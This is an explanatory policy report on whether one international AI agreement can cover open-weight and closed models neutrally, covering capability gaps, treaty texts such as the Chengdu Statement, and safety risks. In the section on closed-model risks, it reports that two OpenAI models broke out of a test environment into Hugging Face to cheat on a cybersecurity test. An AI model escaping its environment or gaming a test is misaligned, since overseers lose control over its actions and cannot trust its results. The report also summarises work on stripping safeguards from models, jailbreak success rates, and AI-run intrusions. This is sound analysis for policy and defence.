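# Can one international AI agreement cover open-weight and closed models without favouring either?

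## What open-weight and closed models are, and what it would mean to favour neither

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or DeepSeek, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is open-weight. If the developer keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through an app or an API, the model is closed. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the provider's computers. An international agreement on AI would have to deal with both kinds of model, but a clause that is routine for one kind of developer can be impossible for the other to follow.

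### What a user can do with each kind

Someone who downloads the weights has the model itself. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what that person gains. They can run the model privately, without sending data back to the developer. They can adapt it to a particular job, usually by fine-tuning (further training that changes how an existing model behaves). They pay only for computing, and nobody can alter or retire the version they have built on.

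How much a user can benefit from open weights depends on their hardware. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models fit on a personal device while others need specialised machines. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). Even at half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in working memory. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, points out more generally that a download does little for people who lack cloud infrastructure or technical training.

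An API customer gets a model's answers but never holds the model. Every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can record it, filter it, refuse it or close the customer's account. The developer can also change the model overnight or withdraw it. According to *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the US Commerce Department has already forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline under an export-control order. James Landay, who directs the institute, sees this as a preview of governments bargaining with access to closed models.

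A similar order against Kimi K3 could shut Moonshot's own service, and perhaps those of other companies that host the model, but it could not remove the copies on private disks. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission from the European think tank CFG, describes how published weights spread over mirror sites, torrents and peer-to-peer networks. The developer can delete its own copy and revoke the licence, but neither step deletes anyone else's copy. The developer also cannot force a fix onto those copies, because users choose whether to install a new version, and those who have removed the safeguards (any measures meant to stop harmful use) are the least likely to do so.

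### The steps between closed and open

Several forms of release fall between open-weight and closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The steps below follow the same idea, but they separate out two features that matter for writing rules: whether outsiders can fine-tune the model, and whether the developer vets people before they download it.

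| Step | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| App only | Answers inside the developer's own product | Filter, monitor, ban users, change or withdraw the model |
| API | Answers delivered to the customer's own software | The same, with less sight of what happens to the answers |
| API with fine-tuning | A customised version that stays on the developer's machines | The same, and also screen the customer's training data |
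| Gated download | The weights, once the developer approves the applicant | Choose the first recipients |
| Open weights | The weights, with no approval needed | Set licence terms and try to enforce them |
| Open data and code | The weights plus the training data, code and documentation | Set licence terms and try to enforce them |

The biggest difference is between the third and fourth rows, where the model leaves the developer's machines. Requiring approval to download the model slows the spread of copies, but only until one approved recipient passes the file on. Models in the first three rows are not always safe either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API. In such a case, the developer can at least shut down the altered version.

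A model can also move from one level of access to another. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its website and API and promised the weights by 27 July 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. While the weights were unavailable, Kimi K3 was in practice a closed model.

People often call everything below the break "open source", which causes confusion. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, uses "open weights" for trained models that anyone can download and run, and "open source" for those released with their training data and code as well, so that others can study or reproduce the work. Landay calls releasing the weights alone "open distribution". Few prominent models are open source in Lambert's sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of training data that the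 Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for. Lambert lists the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 and EleutherAI's Pythia as complete releases, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that published its national model's weights, data and training code. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, with much but not all of their training data public.

Licences also complicate the term "open source". Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2, under its own modified version of a standard permissive licence, and Willison judged the result "not quite open source". A treaty clause that exempted "open source" models would therefore exempt almost none of the models that governments argue about if the term were read strictly, but nearly all of the downloadable ones if it were read loosely.

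### Who makes which kind

The strongest closed models come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin names Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. According to Mozilla, closed models held the first four places on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index on 1 September 2026, and open-weight models held the next four.

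Rules about how models are released therefore affect countries differently, whatever the drafters intend. A limit on publishing weights would fall mainly on Chinese developers, and an obligation to keep records of API customers would fall mainly on American ones. Hedlin thinks this is a practical obstacle to any deal. If the United States proposed safety rules for open-weight models while having no such models capable enough to be restricted by them, China could take the proposal as "a pretext for kneecapping" its industry.

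There are exceptions on both sides. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, which *AI openness*, an article from the OECD's AI policy observatory, describes as a marked shift for a company that had championed the closed approach. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, now the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Meta publishes the weights of some models but withholds those of its most advanced. The French company Mistral also publishes some and withholds others, though CFG puts its models six to twelve months behind the leading American and Chinese ones. CFG says that "nearly all" leading Chinese models come with open weights, and Kimi K3 shows that a Chinese developer may sell access to a model before publishing its weights.

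The national pattern is also recent. On Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases, every entry for 2023 comes from Meta or Mistral, and every entry for 2026 comes from a Chinese company. The line-up could easily change again while a treaty drafted around it is still in force.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It matters to an agreement because it limits how long a restriction on closed models can keep an ability out of general circulation. AISI treats the lag as time in which defenders can use the best closed systems to fix weaknesses before similar abilities appear in models that nobody monitors.

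The newest estimate covers general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time, and matches each leading open-weight model to the first publicly available closed model that had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind, about three months further back than the Chinese leader, Kimi.

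Published estimates of the gap are longer for cybersecurity. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Their measure combines many tests of hacking skill into one score. Epoch AI built the first version from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

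From its own tests, AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each attempted five times. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In the one AISI describes most fully, a 32-step intrusion that might take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

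These figures differ partly because they are measured to different end dates. Raschka's 93 days includes 29 days after Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, during which neither model changed. Measured to the date of publication, the gap was 64 days. AISI compares one release date with another, whereas Epoch counts its six to seven months back from October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, according to Lambert's timeline, so counting back from its release would give roughly four to five months, well inside AISI's range. The two headline figures therefore don't show that the cyber gap widened between July and October.

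The subject tested probably accounts for part of the remaining difference. An Epoch AI analysis published in May 2026 found an average lag of four months in general capability since that January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

The choice of tests may matter more than either. Developers can tune a model to benchmarks whose questions are public, and Epoch AI reports some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. If so, its own index understates the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, supports this, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Two other biases are harder to estimate. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and laboratories may have had equally strong ones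 in private for some time. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underrates them slightly.

Open-weight models trail the leading closed models by roughly three to seven months on current headline figures, though there is a real possibility that the gap is longer on work the models have not practised for. Even ten months is short compared with the years a treaty usually takes. Policy may also affect the gap. For example, Hedlin wants the leading closed laboratories to sell American open-weight developers the right to distil their models, which means training weaker models on their outputs.

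### Three senses of neutrality

"Favouring neither" can mean at least three things. A rule is neutral in text if it uses the same words for open-weight and closed models. It is neutral in burden if both kinds of developer can comply at about the same cost. It is neutral in outcome if both kinds of model pose about the same risk to the public once everyone has complied.

Neutrality in the text is easy to check, since anyone can read the clause. Checking neutrality in burden takes some knowledge of how developers work. Neutrality in outcome is the hardest to check, partly because people disagree about which risks to count. Some would count only marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that publishing some models' weights might enable acute misuse,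 while keeping others closed might hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power. A negotiator who counts concentrated power as a public risk will call different rules neutral from one who counts only hacking and weapons.

Suppose an agreement required any developer that learns of a user misusing its model to end that user's access. The requirement would be worded the same for developers of open-weight and closed models.

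The seller of a closed model can comply through routine work. Its software flags a suspicious series of requests, an employee reviews them, and the company closes the account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, notes that some misuse is hard to detect and that enforcement can get in the way of useful safety research. The company can still close accounts when it detects misuse, though a banned user may come back under another name.

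The publisher of open weights does not see users' requests, does not know who holds copies, and provides no service that it could stop. If it also sells access through an API, as Moonshot does, it can close a user's account there, but the user can carry on with a downloaded copy. Its licence can prohibit certain uses, but CFG notes that users allegedly put Meta's open-weight models to military use although the licence forbade it. AISI concludes that banning users requires control over access, and that nobody can apply bans universally once the weights are public.

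So the clause is neutral in its wording but not in the burden it imposes, because no amount of money would let the publisher comply. Its outcome isn't neutral either, because someone misusing the closed model loses access to it, at least for a while, while someone misusing the open-weight model keeps it.

If a rule requires developers to cut off users who misuse a model, the obvious ways to make it neutral all have drawbacks. Drafters could exempt developers who have no means of cutting anyone off, but then only closed developers would pay for monitoring, and downloaded copies would stay as dangerous as before. They could instead forbid any release that leaves the developer unable to cut users off. The wording would still be the same for everyone, but open-weight developers could comply only by no longer publishing weights. Or drafters could require every developer to reduce misuse by whatever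 means suit its kind of release. Closed developers would go on banning users, and open-weight developers would have to act before publication, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data. This option comes closest to neutral outcomes, provided that measures taken before release work about as well as those taken after it. The evidence for that is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such data filtering as useful for open-weight models, but warns that it can make errors and is difficult to do at scale.

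Other clauses would favour open-weight developers. If an agreement required developers to let independent researchers examine their weights, the publisher of an open-weight model would comply just by releasing it, without any extra work. A closed developer would have to build a secure facility, vet the researchers and accept some added risk of theft.

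## What international AI texts say about open models today

Since 2023, governments have agreed on a number of international AI texts, several of which mention open-source models with approval. None is known to contain a rule on when a developer may publish a model's weights and when it must keep them private. Most are voluntary, and China, where most of the strongest open-weight models come from, has not signed the one binding convention with duties that could apply to developers.

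### The sentence that Washington and Beijing both accepted

The nearest thing to a shared American and Chinese position is a paragraph that digital ministers from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) adopted in Chengdu on 23 July 2026. APEC is a forum of 21 economies that works by consensus and does not make binding law. In paragraph 15 of the *2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Statement* (2026), known as the Chengdu Statement, the ministers encourage members to support open-source models that "employ strong security assurance through development and deployment". Members should do so while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property rights.

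The ministers did not say whether they meant "open-source models" in the strict or the loose sense, and they did not define "strong security assurance". That assurance could mean that the files contain no hidden backdoor, that the model refuses to help with cyberattacks, or that the developer comes from a country the buyer trusts. A model might pass one of these tests and fail the others.

A Chinese official can read the paragraph as endorsing how most leading Chinese laboratories already work. On this reading, security assurance is ordinary good engineering, and each country judges whether its own developers have done it. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes China as staking a claim to open models by presenting them as a global public good.

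An American official can stress the limiting words. The ministers praised "trusted" open-source approaches and encouraged support only for models with strong assurance, which gives a government no reason to support a model it distrusts. Washington acted on such distrust around the start of November, when it ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and stop buying them, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a report by the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times. Microsoft had already made DeepSeek's R1 model available to its customers. Both actions are compatible with paragraph 15.

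The United States could also cite the reference to intellectual property to refuse support for a model whose developer had distilled it from an American one without permission. China could reply that distillation infringes nobody's rights. The ministers did not address this possible dispute.

"Deployment" is harder to interpret for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model can give assurances up to the day of release, but after that other people deploy the model. No open-weight developer can give an assurance that holds for every copy, but most could probably give one that covers only checks before publication and the developer's own service.

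Other paragraphs of the Chengdu Statement make it easy for closed developers to accept. In paragraph 3, the ministers acknowledge members' "different approaches" to AI policy. In paragraph 11, they encourage members to share AI knowledge and technologies, but only voluntarily and on "mutually acceptable terms", so an American company can keep its weights private without going against anything its government accepted. The statement does not mention closed models.

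A day later, members at an APEC forum on AI, also in Chengdu, repeated the sentence on supporting open-source models word for word. But APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) leaves out the ministers' remark on the "important role" of trusted open-source approaches and their call to cooperate with open-source communities. It also puts the sentence in a paragraph that opens by commending "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches". Negotiators probably regarded the sentence itself as settled.

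### The other agreements

The Chengdu Statement is one of at least nine international texts or initiatives that bear on the question.

| Text or initiative | Who accepted it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | The G7 governments, for companies to adopt | Voluntary |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, from several countries including China | Voluntary |
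| Council of Europe Framework Convention, open for signature since September 2024 | Signatories include the US, UK and EU, but not China | Binding on states that ratify, once in force |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries including China, but not the US or UK | Voluntary |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | The UN General Assembly, without a vote | Creates two bodies, with no duties for developers |
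| India summit declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Voluntary |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries including China, but not the US | Treaty creating an organisation |
| Chengdu Statement, July 2026 | APEC's members, including the US and China | Voluntary |
| US-China AI dialogue, September 2026 | The US and China | Political agreement |

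The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote the convention to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention covers activities in the life cycle of AI systems, meaning systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A public authority that uses AI to decide who gets a benefit has the same duties whether it runs a downloaded model or buys answers through an API, so to that extent the convention is neutral between the two.

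The convention provides much less guidance on releasing a model. Weights can't run without software and a computer, so lawyers could argue about whether publishing them makes an "AI system" available at all. The EU's AI Act avoids some of that argument by setting separate obligations for models. The convention also generally exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. Each state may choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies directly or to take other suitable measures. Two governments could therefore ratify the same text and treat the same open-weight release differently.

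The convention may also require more paperwork from some users than from others. Authorities have to document systems that could significantly affect people's rights, so that those affected can challenge a decision. An agency with a downloaded model can keep the exact version used for the decision, while an API customer must rely on the records the provider supplies. Neither necessarily learns much about the training data.

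The G7 code deals more directly with the daily work of AI companies. It lists eleven actions for organisations building the most advanced systems, with no separate track for open-weight models. Under the code, companies should test for risks before release. After release, they should monitor for misuse and vulnerabilities to the extent appropriate to the level of risk. Open-weight developers cannot do that monitoring on downloaded copies. But the code also suggests rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which these developers can do as easily as anyone.

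The code's security advice also fits open releases poorly. It says companies should protect their systems against theft and intrusion, and it lists securing model weights as one possible measure. This suits a company that plans to keep its weights private, but one that plans to publish them needs to guard them only until the release date. The G7 governments did not say whether deliberate publication could ever count as a security failure, so the code offers no guidance on whether to publish weights.

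The companies that signed the Seoul commitments dealt with this more carefully, promising security controls for "unreleased model weights", which leaves room to publish weights later. Each company also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The signatories included closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Meta, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which have all published weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the first sixteen signatories.

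Of all these texts, the Seoul commitments come closest to a substantive common rule. Signatories agree to consider the context of deployment and foreseeable misuse, which for an open-weight model should include users removing the safeguards. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own mitigations. Two companies could therefore both claim to comply even if one withheld its model because it assumed users would remove the safeguards, while the other tested only the version it planned to publish, found the risk tolerable and released it.

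The two most recent large AI summits mostly treated openness as a question of access. In Paris, signatories said they wanted AI to be open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy, but did not distinguish open weights from open data or open markets. The UK declined to sign, complaining that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The declaration from the India summit a year later won the support of both the UK and the US. It says that open-source AI applications, where appropriate, help systems spread and adapt. The softer wording probably helped win that support, but "where appropriate" lets a government endorse the declaration without supporting any particular release.

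### New bodies at the UN and in Shanghai

Two permanent forums could eventually produce something more definite on open models. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is to summarise evidence each year without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue brings governments and other interested groups together to talk. The founding resolution puts the development of open-source software, open data and open AI models on the Dialogue's agenda.

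The UN resolution recognises open models mainly as something to develop and lists safe and trustworthy AI as a separate topic. It contains no guidance for delegates on what to do if the two conflict. American support is also uncertain. The resolution passed without a vote, but when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against. A panel report on the risks of publishing weights could still inform negotiators, though the US government would feel little obligation to accept its findings.

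China has helped found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. According to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but WAICO is separate from the UN.

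Of the treaties in this group, WAICO's founding agreement has the most direct reported link to open source. Zweifel-Keegan lists promoting open-source collaboration among its aims, along with narrowing digital divides and making AI safe and accessible. This summary doesn't quote the charter, so it leaves unclear whether members must do anything and whether "open-source" means published weights or something stricter. An aim of this kind would normally guide an organisation's programmes and leave companies free to choose how they release their models.

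Many of the founders probably want independence from foreign providers. Zweifel-Keegan notes executives' worry that Washington's order cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's latest models would hurt sales of American AI abroad. The order has since been reversed. Zweifel-Keegan also doubts that Chinese open models will bring full independence, because adopters would still be tied to Chinese designs and hardware requirements. Publishing weights suits Beijing too, because it lacks the computing power to serve the world centrally and each adopting country pays to run its own copy.

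WAICO could therefore develop rules that work well for open-weight models but have little support where most leading closed models are made. Its members can agree on openness more easily than APEC's can, partly because the United States is not a member of WAICO.

### The US-China dialogue

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the United States and China agreed to new direct talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held a first dialogue in September, during a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

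Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, quotes both announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions open models. The passages match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government writes "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

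Previews of the November round did not mention open models either. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely subjects: agreeing on what counts as a major risk; settling which incidents to report, how quickly, and what follows if a country fails to report one; and giving more countries a voice. In a 10 November speech quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

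Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement. It mentions neither a separate session of the AI dialogue nor any discussion of open models. Five days later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date for the next dialogue. It is therefore unclear whether officials held the promised round as a separate meeting, and there is no public evidence that the two governments discussed open-weight models.

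Bessent's other remarks suggest that such a discussion would be difficult. After Shenzhen, the Treasury secretary told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He did not single out open-weight models, but most leading Chinese models are open-weight.

Testing before release looks like the most promising subject for both countries. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. These duties matter more for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw weights after publishing them. Officials would first have to agree on what "release" means. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 before it published the weights, so a duty to test before release could apply at either date. A test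 before the API launch would treat Moonshot like any closed developer, but it might not show how the model behaves once users have removed its safeguards, which a regulator would most want to know before the weights are published.

The incident channel would work better for closed models than for open-weight ones. If a closed American model helped someone attack a Chinese power company, the US government could ask the developer to search its logs and close the account. If the attacker had used a downloaded Chinese model, the developer might have no logs to search and could not recall the copies. The Chinese government could still warn other countries, which would help potential victims prepare.

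### Whether these texts accommodate both kinds of model

Existing international AI texts arguably favour neither open-weight nor closed models. No known text treats publishing weights as wrong in itself or requires closed developers to publish theirs. The United States and China have both endorsed positive statements about open-source AI, in India and at APEC. A government that endorsed such statements and now proposed a general ban on open-weight models would have to explain why it had changed its mind.

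The texts seem to agree less when applied to a particular model. Suppose two laboratories train equally capable models, and tests show that each can break into a well-defended company network. One laboratory plans to sell access and the other plans to publish the weights. If both had signed the Seoul commitments, each would compare the result with its own threshold. If neither had signed, the G7 code might serve as advice, but no text in the table would clearly forbid either release. APEC members could demand strong security assurance, but each would decide what that means. The US-China dialogue might produce a shared definition of major risk, but the two governments have not announced one.

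The texts give even less guidance on whether the two laboratories should face the same test. A regulator could treat them identically by testing both models with safeguards switched on, as ordinary users would meet them, but this would miss what people can do with a modified copy of the open-weight model. If the regulator instead tested each model in the form that a determined attacker could obtain, the open-weight laboratory would face a much harder test. It would argue, with some justification, that the rule was pushing it towards a closed release. The right choice depends partly on marginal risk, and none of the texts includes a method for measuring it.

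The texts accommodate developers of both open-weight and closed models largely because they require little of either, and the public faces much the same risks as before. That may be all that voluntary statements could achieve, though they do give negotiators some wording to build on. "Strong security assurance" is probably the most useful phrase, because both Washington and Beijing have accepted it. Defining it precisely would remove the ambiguity that made it acceptable. Many open-weight models might fail if it required safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Nearly all of them could pass if it required only clean files and no backdoors, but the assurance would then not cover how much a model could help an attacker.

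## How the safety risks of publishing weights and selling access differ

Safety is the usual reason for regulating open-weight models more strictly than closed ones. A developer that publishes weights gives up nearly every control it would otherwise have after release. Closed developers keep those controls but can fail to use them, and their models also carry some risks that open-weight models largely avoid. Researchers have measured parts of this comparison, but claims about how much harm a particular release adds, which matters most for a rule, still rest mostly on argument.

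### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The first argument for treating open-weight models strictly is that developers can't recall published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". The decision to publish therefore also covers abilities that users may discover only months later.

Published models also lose their safeguards easily. Some safeguards are separate programs on the provider's computers, such as a filter that screens requests, and these stay behind when someone downloads the weights. Others are trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a crime, and AISI says people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a research review, reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight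 text models to disable their safeguards. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless work, and standard tests often failed to show the change.

The third problem is that nobody sees how people use the copies, so an open-weight developer cannot cut off users who misuse its model. It also cannot learn from that use how to make its next model safer.

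Finally, no developer can repair a flaw in every copy of an open-weight model. Even users who install a corrected version have to separately repair any models they built from the original. *Open Technical Problems* describes open-weight models passing through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across several jurisdictions. Some of the people in that chain will have moved on to other projects.

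All four problems matter more when the model has more dangerous abilities. There would be little reason to recall a model with no dangerous abilities, even though recalling it would be just as impossible.

### Risks that remain when a developer keeps the weights

Weights that a developer keeps private can still be stolen. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter to American policymakers signed by a group of technology companies, warns that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". A thief could do anything with the weights that someone who downloads published weights can, and the public might never learn that the copy existed. But the signatories cite no actual theft, so they support this risk only by argument. Theft would also usually give fewer people the model than publication does, unless the thief published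 it.

There is better evidence that users can get past a closed model's safeguards without stealing anything. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when allowed ten attempts. Attack success rates had been falling, and a developer can watch for repeated attempts and strengthen its filters. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that fine-tuning a closed model through an API can also remove safeguards, and that rules aimed only at downloads would not cover this.

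Closed models have already been useful to serious attackers. According to the professional association ISACA, a Chinese-backed group used Anthropic's Claude to run intrusions in which AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Human operators stepped in at only four to six decision points per intrusion.

Misuse is easier to find with closed models because the developer can see it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic's misuse data covers only Anthropic's own models, and that more skilled attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid being watched. A count of known incidents would therefore tend to make closed models look worse than they are relative to open-weight ones.

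Reselling accounts weakens the developer's controls because a customer who passes the identity check can sell access to someone who would have failed it. The developer still receives every request and can close the account, but it no longer knows who is using it.

Closed developers can also have accidents that outsiders are unlikely to spot. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, notes that OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests that summer. Most of them got in by basic means, such as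 reusing exposed passwords or keys. In August, AISI warned that harm may come from capable agents inside a developer's own research setting as well as from deliberate misuse of public models (UKTN, 2026).

These accidents are weak evidence against closed release, because they happened during testing. Open-weight developers also test their models privately before publishing them, and could have the same accidents. The accidents show, however, that a rule covering only release would miss a danger from both kinds of developer.

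The last risk is dependence on one company. If thousands of organisations use the same closed model, a single fault, break-in or government order can affect all of them at once. This happened in June 2026, when a US export-control order took Anthropic's most powerful models offline. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* argues that Anthropic, in protesting, had made the case for open weights on its own behalf. Developers can't keep the ability to cut off criminals and avoid this risk entirely, because a government can use the same control to cut off a hospital.

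### What the tests measure

In July 2026, AISI published the most direct comparison of the two kinds of model and found open-weight models a few months behind closed ones in hacking ability. It used 70 short tasks, including 18 at the easiest level, which a technically minded non-expert could usually solve, and 8 at the hardest, which called for ten or more years of experience. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

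Price may matter as much as the scores. One full run on the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one Claude Opus run. Those attempts might all fail against a difficult target, because DeepSeek's model got less far on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier that was not among the strongest at hacking. But attackers who try thousands of poorly defended targets probably care more about cost than peak ability.

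AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a mixed picture:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Strongest US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
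| Score on a test of turning browser flaws into working attacks | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws, out of 41, used to run any code the attacker chose | – | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, still well behind the two most reliable closed models, which did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended company but is little evidence that it could attack a well-guarded one.

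For these tests, the two institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, even though the institutes first published their findings before the weights were available for anyone to alter. The scores therefore compare what the models can do rather than what a criminal could get out of them. The gap in what a criminal could get is probably smaller, because the criminal would first have to get past the closed model's safeguards.

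### What attackers have used

The newest evidence from real attacks is a report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which on 24 November 2026 described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers are combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software, originally written for authorised security testing, directs an AI model through an attack. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent example.

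The NCSC evidence shows that attackers use open-weight models, as advocates of restrictions feared, but also closed models through resold accounts. Keeping weights private hasn't stopped criminals from using closed models. The NCSC gave no figures for how many attacks involved each kind, which is what a negotiator would most need to know. Removing open-weight models would change little if resold access is nearly as cheap and convenient, but it could change a great deal if developers are good at finding and closing resold accounts.

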